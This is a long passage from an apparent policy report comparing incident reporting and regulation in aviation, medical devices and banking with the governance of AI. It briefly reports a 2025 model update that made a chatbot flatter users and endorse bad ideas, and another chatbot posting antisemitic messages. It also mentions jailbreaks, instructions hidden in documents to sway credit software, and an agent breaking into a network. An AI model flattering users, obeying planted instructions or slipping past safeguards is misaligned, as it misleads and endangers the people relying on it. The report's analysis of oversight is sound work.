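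The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975. It received no reports in six months, according to *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. The pilots' union said the system would not work if reports went to the FAA, since the agency also punishes pilots. NASA, which does aviation research but has no power over pilots' licences, took over the reports in April 1976, and the FAA pays for the work.

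A pilot who has misheard an instruction can report it to NASA on a form with a detachable strip for their name. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it without keeping a copy, so the pilot has proof of filing and NASA has no name to disclose. Analysts delete other identifying details and warn the FAA, or whoever else can act, about urgent hazards. They also publish some of the reports in a public database.

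In FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency promises not to seek the identity of anyone involved or to use the reports for enforcement. It may still learn of a violation from another source and record it. But it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the pilot:

- broke the rule inadvertently;
- was not involved in a crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of competence;
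- has had no violation on record in the past five years;
- sent the report within ten days.

NASA forwards reports about crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. The reports contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight. According to AOPA, about 42% of reports involve no infraction, so pilots do not file only to protect themselves. NASA concedes that nobody can count the accidents the system has prevented. Because reporting is voluntary, the totals also can't show how common a problem is.

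### Device failures and recalls

A US device manufacturer has 30 calendar days to tell the FDA that its product may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would probably cause one if it happened again. If the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, it has five working days to report. A hospital has ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer.

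Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, although the FDA can order one. A recall can leave the product where it is. For example, a software patch that fixes an infusion pump's dose calculations can count as a recall. Manufacturers generally have ten working days to report a correction that reduces a risk to health.

These duties suit devices that malfunction, such as a pump that delivers the wrong dose, better than software that gives a wrong opinion. If a triage tool ranks a patient with a serious infection too low, it has not broken down, and staff may never connect the delay with its ranking. In its guidance on updates to AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA asks manufacturers how they will track diagnostic errors that do not meet the criteria for an adverse event.

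### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

A change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission to the FDA. That is a heavy burden for software that its maker could improve every few months. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get approval for specific future updates along with the original device. The plan describes the changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA issued its current guidance on these plans in August 2025.

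One of the FDA's examples is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software to reduce false alarms, provided that it still detects almost as many real emergencies. The FDA leaves the figures blank, but if the original detects 90% of emergencies and the plan permits a loss of two percentage points, the retrained version must detect at least 88%. Suppose it gives far fewer false alarms and detects 89.5% of 2,000 test emergencies. With 95% confidence, its true detection rate is above about 88.4%, so the manufacturer can release it without a new submission, but must update the labelling, inform users and document the change. With only 500 test emergencies, the same score would put the lower limit at about 87.2%, and the update would fail.

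The plan compares every update with the original device, so small losses cannot build up from one version to the next. Risk can build up in this way when AI developers use the latest rival model as their baseline.

If the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new submission before it can make that claim, because the approved plan contains no method for testing predictions. In another example, a manufacturer retrains its ventilator software exactly as planned but has to check the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan. It also needs a new submission.

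*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The study did not identify the barriers. One may be that a manufacturer has to know before launch what it will want to change and how it will test the result.

### When a bank validates a model again

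Mortgage defaults can take years to appear, so a bank that waited for them would discover a faulty model very late. Many lenders therefore also watch whether current applicants still resemble the people in the development data. A common measure is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (current share − original share) × ln(current share / original share)

Suppose 50% of the original applicants had low-risk scores, 30% medium and 20% high. This year the shares are 25%, 30% and 45%. The low-risk group contributes 0.17, the medium group nothing and the high-risk group 0.20, so the index is about 0.38. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.25 is a large shift. The model may still be accurate for these applicants, but the bank has reason to check before lending to many more of them.

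Validators also look at overrides. If loan officers reject a third of the model's recommendations, and their decisions turn out better, the model probably needs work. Other reasons to validate the model again include a new kind of loan, a change in the economy, and a material change to the model.

The 2011 US guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year. SR 26-2, its replacement, leaves the timetable largely to the bank. That is reasonable for a model that predicts visitor numbers at branches, where an annual review could cost more than the errors. For a mortgage model, a bank would be wise to schedule regular reviews as well as set a trigger for extra ones, because a slow decline in performance may never activate the trigger.

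### Which AI updates trigger a new assessment

Frontier developers have mostly tied reassessment to gains in capability. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a gain equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also called for reassessment after significant changes to how it deploys an existing model, such as releasing the weights, if they made the earlier assessment inapplicable.

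Such triggers make sense for catastrophic misuse, but a model can become worse for its users without becoming more capable. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its review found that the update had done well in standard tests, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on the release measured flattery.

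Changes to the surrounding software can cause harmful output even if the model stays the same. In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, posted antisemitic messages over about 16 hours. xAI blamed a change to code that ran before the model received a request, and said the underlying model was not the cause. A developer that reassesses only new models would have had no reason to test that change.

An FDA-style change plan would suit many of these updates. The developer would list the changes it expects to make, including changes to instructions, tools and filters, and set a minimum test result for each. Such a plan would have helped with GPT-4o only if it had included a test for flattery.

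A deployer can do something similar. The hospital group could ask the triage vendor for notice before the underlying model changes, then run the new version on the same 1,000 patient records and check the results separately for patients who need an interpreter. The vendor may be unable to give notice if its contract with the developer allows unannounced updates.

### What frontier developers tell one another

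A fault that one developer finds may also exist in its rivals' models. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's six members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about such problems. The Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, sets out the terms.

The agreement covers three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards); threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A company that receives a new jailbreak may use it to test and repair its own safeguards, but not for purposes unrelated to safety and security. Without this limit, a list of a competitor's weaknesses would have commercial value.

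In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, and had used it to improve their safeguards. The Forum didn't say how many exchanges had taken place or give an example of a fault that a member had fixed as a result. Secrecy about live weaknesses is justified, but publishing the yearly number of exchanges and the typical time taken to fix a fault would reveal little. Without these figures, outsiders must rely on the Forum's own claim that the arrangement works. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers next.

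The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this exchange from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after a defined event. It argues that near misses and early warnings usually belong in voluntary channels, because broad compulsory rules would make serious cases harder to spot and companies wary of sharing. Aviation supports part of this argument, since it has long had both compulsory and voluntary reporting. But aviation's voluntary reports go to a public agency and the lessons reach every pilot, whereas the Forum's reports go to six companies.

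In August 2026, a coalition published a draft for a broader exchange, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the coalition includes more than 120 organisations, among them Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, and wants participants to disclose certain mishaps with AI agents and keep detailed records of them. Cybersecurity Dive reports that participants would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of data, four business days to notify the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, subject to security concerns.

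### Public databases and the missing denominator

The public AI Incident Database took aviation as its model and began with sponsorship from the Partnership on AI. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025, which ranged from Tesla crashes to a helpline chatbot that gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders. Volunteers and editors compile the entries mostly from news stories. Journalists can usually establish who was harmed, but not which data or design decision caused the harm.

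The editors have tried to fill this gap by recording public responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents have one. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that neither this database nor its main counterpart, AIAAIC, offers any incentive to report.

Investigators can learn much more about an incident when they have access to detailed information. Richards and colleagues cite research on the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian, which identified 24 sources of risk, some of them organisational and cultural. The researcher could draw on published reports from transport investigators, but most AI incidents have no equivalent reports.

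Even with a complete list of incidents, nobody can judge how risky a system is without knowing how much people use it and for what, so somebody has to publish that information. Ten bad rankings from a triage tool would be alarming after 1,000 patients but much less so after 10 million.

The Partnership on AI has recommended this as one of four practices for documenting a general-purpose model's effects after release. Pratt and Tanjaya, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, set them out:

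- Share information on usage, for example by sector, country and purpose.
- Support research on wider effects, such as those on jobs and energy use.
- Report incidents and violations of the terms of use, with what the company did about them.
- Publish summaries of user feedback and explain how the company follows it up.

Pratt and Tanjaya found that developers collect some of this information but generally do not share it, even in summary. Obstacles to sharing include privacy, trade secrets and fear of lawsuits. Developers, app makers and deployers can also each say that another company should report. For open models, the original developer may not know who is using the model. In 2026, after Pratt and Tanjaya reported these findings, the Partnership counted who follows its practices.

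Reporting a fault to the right company is difficult too. In July, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released FLARE-AI, a system that lets anyone file a single report and sends it to every organisation that needs it (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). At launch, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports.

### Should AI copy aviation's reporting system?

Many people have proposed an incident reporting system for AI like the one in aviation. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* recommends a confidential database where AI professionals could raise concerns. Ouyang's *Stratospheric safety standards* describes a proposal by researchers at MIT and elsewhere to offer limited immunity to people who report unsafe AI tools in health care, and to have an independent body examine tools that malfunction. Existing AI reporting schemes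 have some of the features that made aviation's system work.

| | Aviation system | Forum's agreement | AI Incident Database | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone, but mostly aviation staff | Six developers | Anyone, mostly from news stories | Participating organisations |
| Who runs it | NASA | An industry body | Independent editors | Participating organisations |
| What the reporter gets | Anonymity and a limited waiver of penalties | Confidentiality and rivals' information | Nothing | Confidentiality and shared lessons |
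| Who learns the lessons | Everyone | Members | Everyone | Participants, and the public in some cases |

Incident reports are useful in aviation because pilots often work under the same conditions. The crews who misread the Washington clearance worked for different airlines but flew the same approach under the same instructions. AI failures can also have a shared cause, since fifty hospitals may use tools built on one model. But a hospital that learns of a fault in the model usually has to wait for the developer to fix it, whereas a pilot who has read about a confusing clearance can query it the next morning.

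A pilot also normally knows when something has gone wrong, whereas a nurse may not notice that an AI system's ranking is bad. Incident reports about AI would therefore need to be supplemented with automatic records and routine checks of patient outcomes.

Aviation's legal protection for people who report incidents is harder to copy. The FAA can waive a penalty because it imposes the penalty itself, but AI developers also fear lawsuits and lost customers, which a regulator cannot simply waive. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a proposal by the researcher Chatzipanagiotis to separate incident reports under the EU's AI Act from liability. This would require legislation and careful limits. Aviation's waiver does not cover accidents, so giving a developer immunity after its agent had broken into another company's network would go beyond the protection pilots get.

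Anonymity is another problem. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but a detailed account of a frontier model's failure may reveal which of a handful of companies was involved. Removing enough detail to prevent that could also remove what others would learn from the report. Individual employees would be easier to protect, and they may know about near misses that their employer would prefer to keep quiet.

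No AI scheme yet has a host like NASA. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, points out in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that the SAFE draft admits governments only as observers and leaves control with the participating organisations. In the United States, NIST is a plausible host because it neither punishes AI companies nor competes with them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) notes that bills in Congress have proposed voluntary reporting at NIST.

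Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because people are less candid when they could be fined. They suggest a separate system for each. Some US states now set deadlines for developers to report serious incidents, which helps with accountability, but developers still need a way to report near misses.

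Wei and Heim also favour collecting reports from several kinds of people. The FAA receives reports of an estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, partly because it draws on at least ten sources besides its main one. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. For an AI triage tool, the nurse may know what happened to the patient, the vendor may know which version was running, and the developer may know what had changed in the model.

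Health care is probably the best place to start. Hospitals use similar AI tools for similar decisions, and a 2005 US law already keeps much of the safety information they give to registered patient safety organisations confidential and out of most lawsuits. Those organisations could collect reports about AI tools now. Each report would need to include the product and version, so that an odd ranking in one emergency department could be matched with the same fault in another.

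## Whether sector rules fit general-purpose AI

Regulators in aviation, medicine and banking wrote most of their rules for products with one stated purpose, but the same large language model can discuss a rash, a loan application and a thunderstorm. By late 2026 regulators in all three sectors had begun to deal with such models, mostly through proposals, questions and advice to their own staff.

### Banking: a gap in the guidance

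SR 26-2, the US guidance on model risk at banks, excludes generative AI and AI agents. In a footnote, the Federal Reserve and the other regulators call these models "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to choose suitable controls for them. The guidance still covers a machine learning model that estimates an applicant's chance of default, because such a model is neither generative nor agentic, but it doesn't cover software that only follows fixed rules. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

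On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced a framework in *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54) to help examiners evaluate how banks use AI, including in credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. Under the framework, a bank can classify each use by the possible consequences of failure, the authority given to the system and the degree of human oversight, which matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

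Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains two kinds of oversight. A loan officer who approves each decision before it goes out is "in the loop", while a manager who watches the system send out decisions and can stop it is "on the loop". The firm also notes that the framework sets no expectations or enforceable standards for banks. An examiner who learns that a bank never tested its lending assistant can use the framework to decide what to ask, but cannot cite the bank for violating it. Many US banks also answer to the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and the OCC does not direct those agencies' examiners.

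### Aviation: generative AI comes later

EASA sorts AI by how it shares work with people. Level 0 systems process information with no link to a decision. Level 1 systems help a person gather information or decide, and Level 2 systems make decisions or act under human oversight. Level 3 systems can operate with little or no real-time human involvement.

EASA's first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, cover Levels 1 and 2. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they apply to supervised learning, which uses labelled examples such as pictures marked "runway", and unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in unlabelled data. EASA left generative AI for a later extension.

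The follow-up has not closed that gap. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a new concept paper that adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works through explicit rules and logic. The announcement does not list generative AI among the additions. A second rule proposal, meant to adapt the general requirements to specific areas of aviation, was due in 2026 but had not appeared when Ryan reported on the work in September. EASA's conference that month included language models as a research topic.

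A manufacturer can still bring an unusual system to EASA. The agency has applied earlier concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, according to its AI roadmap.

### Medicine: what the maker intends

The FDA regulates medical devices, and whether software counts as a device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. A law of 2016 took some decision support software out of the definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued in January, explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

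- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or published guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions. Software that advises patients does not qualify.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

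The FDA doubts that anyone can do such a review during a critical, time-sensitive decision, so the hospital group's triage tool would probably be a device. Software that suggests diagnoses at a routine appointment might not be. Software that gives a single specific answer usually fails the third condition. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

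By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none with generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. Yet UpDoc advertises its diabetes app, cleared in December 2025, as the first cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models". According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, the language model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose under a plan set by the patient's doctor. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a "Conversation Service" but never mentions a language model, and it compares the app with an older insulin dosing system. The spokesperson's statement and UpDoc's claim are consistent if the government counts only devices whose medical function is itself generative.

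In August the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. The FDA's page for it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is not guidance and changes no policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) finds that the paper also does not settle which generative functions count as devices. For many developers, that question matters more than anything else in the paper.

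### One language model in three jobs

Suppose three companies build products on the same language model. One product suggests diagnoses to a doctor, another drafts credit decisions for a bank, and the third advises pilots on where to land in bad weather.

A doctor might enter a patient's symptoms, temperature and blood results into software that lists three possible diagnoses. This is close to one of the FDA's examples of software it would not regulate. The hardest of the FDA's conditions to meet is that the doctor can review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA recommends a plain description of the data behind the software and the studies that tested it, but a company that licenses its model from someone else may not know what data trained it. The model can give plausible reasons for its answer, but they may have little to do with how it produced that answer.

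If the doctor also uploads an X-ray for analysis, that function is a device. A product sold to patients for diagnosis would also be a device. The FDA does not currently oversee general commercial chatbots, so its rules do not apply when a patient asks one the same question.

SR 26-2 does not apply to the credit software, which uses a language model to read an application, recommend a refusal and draft the letter. If a conventional model calculated the applicant's score and the language model only wrote the letter, the guidance would cover the score but not the letter. An OCC examiner could still ask about the whole arrangement. The bank's legal duties also stay the same, including the duty to give rejected applicants its main reasons, but a language model can make those reasons harder to establish.

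The aviation software compares airports when storms close the planned one. Companies are already demonstrating similar aids. Ryan describes a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options, though the company insists that the pilot still decides. Ordinary aircraft certification applies if a manufacturer installs the software in an aircraft, but it does not cover a chatbot on the pilot's own phone. EASA would class the installed function as Level 1, but its proposed AI rules do not cover generative models, so the agency would have to set the terms for that project.

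| Use | What applies in late 2026 | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting diagnoses | US device law, if the task is urgent, involves images or signals, or the doctor cannot review the basis | Decision support that meets all four conditions; general chatbots |
| Drafting credit decisions | Lending law, and OCC examiners' questions at national banks | SR 26-2 |
| Advising pilots | Ordinary certification if the software is part of the aircraft, with terms set for the project | EASA's proposed AI rules; a chatbot on a phone |

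In all three sectors, a product tends to face less scrutiny when a person makes the final decision. This makes sense only if the person actually checks the output. A loan officer with 60 drafts to approve in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If three are wrong, the officer has to find them among drafts that are all worded with equal confidence. The FDA describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, and considers it worse when a decision is urgent. EASA also warns that simply putting a human in the loop is not enough.

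Regulators in medicine, finance and aviation give little attention to a model that a hospital, a bank and an airline share. If an update made the model worse at arithmetic, which it does for all three, each would have to discover the problem separately.

### The argument for copying the older sectors

Many people find it strange that a powerful AI model needs less outside approval than an infusion pump. *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, an essay written when GPT-4 was new, argues that AI safety processes are far below the standards of much less dangerous industries. It points out that nobody would let a manufacturer build faster aircraft without fixing the cause of an earlier crash.

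The comparison with aviation, medicine and finance justifies copying those sectors' rules only if the rules made the older products safer, AI resembles those products in the ways the rules depend on, and institutions can apply the rules to AI.

### Did the rules make the older products safer?

Flying has become much safer since the 1960s, while aviation rules have grown. By itself, this is weak evidence that the rules work, because engines, radar and weather forecasts also improved, and airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes. Individual rules are easier to judge. After an airliner crashed near Washington in December 1974, the FAA required large airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Crashes in which a working aircraft flew into a hillside then became much rarer.

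Medicine offers an even better comparison. Around 1960, regulators in West Germany, Britain and elsewhere allowed the sale of thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 children. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly asked the manufacturer for more evidence of safety, and the drug never went on sale in the United States. The number of affected American children was very small, and most of their mothers had received the drug in trials or from abroad. The same product caused far less harm where a regulator had held it back. (Thalidomide was a drug, and Congress did not require approval for high-risk devices until 1976.)

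The evidence that sector rules reduce harm is weakest for bank models. The 2011 guidance was only nine months old when JPMorgan's reviewers approved the flawed model that preceded its $6 billion loss. No comparison as clear as the one for thalidomide shows that banks lose less money when they follow such guidance.

Critics can also point to the 737 MAX and the PIP breast implants, which passed through two of the most demanding regulatory systems. Defenders reply that in both cases the company hid information, so the lesson is to apply the rules more strictly. This is fair up to a point, but if every accident is blamed on poor application, no accident could ever count against the rules. A better test is whether there would have been more harm without the rules, and for airliners and medicines there almost certainly would have been.

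A more awkward objection is that AI is much younger than these sectors. *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management* repeats the saying that aviation's laws were "written in blood", meaning that most of them followed major accidents, and urges AI regulators not to wait for theirs. But if aviation learned most of what it knows from accidents, copying its rules transfers only some of that knowledge. A rule about warning pilots of high ground doesn't help someone assess a chatbot. The habit of investigating each failure and sharing the result does transfer, and hospitals can apply it to small errors long before a disaster. It helps much less with a risk such as a biological weapon, because the first accident could be catastrophic.

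### Does AI have the features the rules depend on?

#### A defined use

An infusion pump delivers fluid, so its maker can list most of the ways it could fail. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA's concern that generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test even a representative sample.

The FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. Examiners test a sample of a medical student's knowledge, a supervisor watches the student work, and others review their work later. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's account, lists ten things that a device might have to demonstrate. For example, it might have to recognise emergencies without sending patients to hospital unnecessarily, resist attempts to push it outside its purpose, and work for people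 with different accents and levels of literacy. The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, such as a "shadow deployment", in which the software processes real cases but staff do not see its answers. Riskier products might need a full clinical trial.

Exams work for people partly because someone who can do a hard task can usually do easier ones. A doctor who can calculate a dose for a newborn can almost certainly read a clock, but a language model that answers a hard question correctly may fail an easier one, or the same question in different words. It may also have seen the exam during training. The FDA's list includes repeated runs and rephrased questions, which can catch some of these failures, and private test questions would make it less likely that the model has already seen the exam.

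A developer can therefore define the use of a product built on a language model, and the FDA would test that finished product. No one can define the use of the model itself, because a hospital's careful statement of purpose does not stop a criminal from using the same model to attack the hospital.

#### A stable design

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Makers can get approval for planned changes in advance, but with generative AI, a model developer that is not part of the application may change the model without notice, unless a contract keeps the model at a specific version.

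An unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, note that testers can often prevent this by fixing the software's random choices and the hardware, but then the test no longer resembles normal use. They propose that standards require stable measurements instead of identical outputs. For example, a diagnostic tool that lists its suggestions in a different order each time would fail a test for identical text, but it could pass a test that runs 1,000 cases 20 times and requires the correct diagnosis to be among its suggestions in at least 95% of cases on every run.

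#### Data on failures

Under the ISO 26262 standard, car makers grade a car's electronic parts by how likely a failure is to cause an accident, how severe the accident would be, and how easily the driver could avoid it. Brakes therefore need stricter safety measures than a warning light. *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management* argues that nobody can grade a language model this way. Its abilities are not fully known, so the worst failure is hard to imagine. It also has few separate parts to analyse, and people are letting it work with less supervision.

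The argument still holds for a general-purpose model, but not for every product that uses one. UpDoc's app, for example, has separate parts, including a fixed algorithm that can be tested like ordinary software. Under the plan the FDA cleared, updated versions must pass every automated test.

The separation has limits, though. Patients can report their blood glucose by voice, and if the app recorded 180 as 118, the algorithm would correctly calculate a dose for the wrong number. The FDA's summary describes tests with patients and clinicians to show that they could use the app safely, but lists clinical studies as "not applicable". A reviewer of a similar product should check both the calculation and how often the conversational part passes on a wrong value.

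#### Few deliberate attackers

Aircraft engineers calculate how often two pumps will both fail by chance, but that calculation doesn't apply if somebody damages both on purpose. Aviation handles sabotage mainly through separate security measures, such as passenger screening and locked cockpit doors. People look for ways to misuse popular AI models every day, so risk assessments for these models can't rely on the odds of chance failures alone.

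The older sectors have some experience with attackers. Banks update their fraud models because criminals change their methods. A 2022 law requires makers of internet-connected medical devices in the United States to plan how they will find and fix security weaknesses, according to the Congressional Research Service. These measures mostly protect a product and its users from outsiders. They would help against a stranger who hides instructions in a document to make the credit software approve a loan. They help less when a customer uses the product to attack someone who has never used it, which is the main worry about frontier models and cyberattacks.

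### Could institutions apply the rules to AI?

Regulators may lack the legal power to examine general-purpose AI, even though they know how to examine products. The FDA says its discussion paper does not address whether its ideas fit the agency's existing authority. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended in 2024 that the FDA identify the legal changes it needs. Others believe the FDA's current powers are flexible enough.

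Regulators also move more slowly than AI developers. Covington points out that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that key guidance followed years later, so formal policy on generative AI could also take years. But companies did not have to wait for the earlier guidance. The FDA accepted the first plans for future updates in 2020, two years before Congress expressly authorised them. EASA's special conditions and the FAA's agreement with Collins Aerospace on a small neural network are also case-by-case decisions. This approach lets a regulator learn from real products, but it takes a lot of specialist time, and other companies may not know what the regulator will accept from them.

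A lack of information may be harder to overcome than a lack of rules. A device maker often cannot describe the internal workings of another company's model. The FDA has suggested that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential information in "master files", which device makers could refer to without seeing. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that drug regulation has a similar arrangement for gel capsules, whose manufacturer may not want to reveal the recipe to the drug company. A developer with plenty of other customers has little reason to file, but it might if large hospital groups refused to buy products built on undocumented models.

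*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that health care providers want technology companies to be responsible, because the makers are best placed to evaluate their tools. This is true of the model's general behaviour, but each hospital still has to check how the tool works with its own patients and staff.

#### The cost of checking

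The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports grading devices by autonomy and consequence. It warns that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber's members include companies that would have to pay for the evidence such a framework requires, but delay can harm patients. Of the 1,000 urgent patients in the hospital group's trial, the triage tool ranked 20 fewer too low than the nurses did. If the group sees 10,000 urgent patients a year and the tool works as well in practice, a year's delay would mean 200 more patients ranked too low.

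In the same trial, the tool did worse than the nurses for patients who needed an interpreter, which is the kind of problem checking is meant to find. If 1,000 of the 10,000 patients need an interpreter, using the tool for everybody would rank 50 more of them too low than the nurses would. Until someone has done the tests, nobody knows whether delaying a tool causes or prevents deaths.

The FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a trial tests only one version of a product and that the cost can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Innolitics helps companies obtain FDA clearance, so it knows the costs and would gain if they fell. The FDA is trying something similar in a pilot programme called TEMPO, which lets companies collect data from real use without first going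 through premarket authorisation.

The right balance between trials before release and monitoring afterwards depends on how common the error is. By the 3/p rule, a trial of 300 patients will probably reveal a fault that affects one patient in 100, but a trial would need about 30,000 patients to reveal one that affects one in 10,000. Few companies could run a trial that large, so monitoring is the only realistic way to find such a rare fault. It makes little sense to rely on monitoring for common faults, because a much smaller trial can find them before release.

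### General standards with sector profiles

Many proposals try to keep what works in the older sectors without copying all of their rules. Bisconti and Galisai recommend two layers of standards. General standards would describe methods that suit most AI systems, such as how to analyse hazards, test robustness and record results. A profile for each sector would add measurements, operating conditions and pass marks. For triage, they suggest one minimum rate for correctly identifying urgent patients and another for non-urgent patients, along with confidence scores that remain accurate across patient groups.

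The general layer cannot set the pass mark because the same error rates produce different results in different settings. Suppose a tool detects 90% of patients with a dangerous infection and correctly clears 90% of those without it. In an intensive care unit where 100 of 1,000 patients have the infection, it raises 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones. In a walk-in clinic where 10 of 1,000 have it, it raises 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Half the alarms are right in intensive care but only one in 12 in the clinic, where staff would soon start to ignore them. A general standard can specify how to measure the tool's detection and clearance rates, but somebody who knows the clinic has to decide whether they are good enough.

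Assessors could give the language model in all three jobs the same test, rephrasing a case many times and counting how often the answer changes. A profile for routine diagnosis might accept one changed answer in 20, while a profile for cockpits might accept none in several thousand. Laboratories could reuse their equipment and skills, and buyers could compare two products because their makers had measured the same thing.

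Regulators have come closer to this arrangement than the gaps in their rules suggest. The FDA's discussion paper and the OCC's framework both grade AI by how independently it acts and how bad a mistake would be. EASA's levels cover independence, and its safety assessments cover the severity of mistakes. EASA is also layering its rules, starting with a general proposal, then adding requirements for particular areas of aviation. In September 2026, it told other aviation authorities that it did not expect them to copy one regulatory model unchanged.

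Two layers can leave gaps between them. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a sector's regulator and a digital technology authority may each assume the other has checked something. A medical device regulator might assume the AI authority had tested a triage tool against malicious instructions, while the AI authority treated this as part of medical safety. A written list of who checks what would prevent most such mistakes. The more serious gap is in fields with no strong regulator. No equivalent of EASA oversees companies that sell AI for hiring, and without a profile their customers must again choose their own limits.

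Sector profiles also miss dangers from the model itself, such as its use in making weapons, because they cover only the uses that a hospital or bank intends. PYMNTS's *Oxford Study Says AI Safety Should Build on Existing Global Standards* reports that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, suggests connecting developers' safety frameworks to the older standards. When a model crossed a capability threshold, its developer would have to conduct a formal review that identified, analysed, evaluated and treated the risks. This would make the companies' work easier for outsiders to follow, but ISO 31000, the source of those steps, sets no limit on acceptable risk. Someone would still have to write the equivalent of a sector profile for frontier models, with pass marks that developers could not set themselves.

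## What has been adopted, and what has become law

Even a sector profile with a sensible pass mark has no effect unless companies use it. Companies often say they have "adopted" a standard, which can mean very different things. If the vendor of the hospital group's triage tool says it has adopted a standard for testing AI in emergency departments, it may have only signed a statement of support, or it may have published a policy explaining how it will follow the standard, or carried out the tests. An outsider may also have checked the results, and a law may require some of these steps.

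Most studies of adoption measure what companies say about themselves, because counting signatures and published policies is much easier than finding out whether a company did the tests.

### What frontier developers have published

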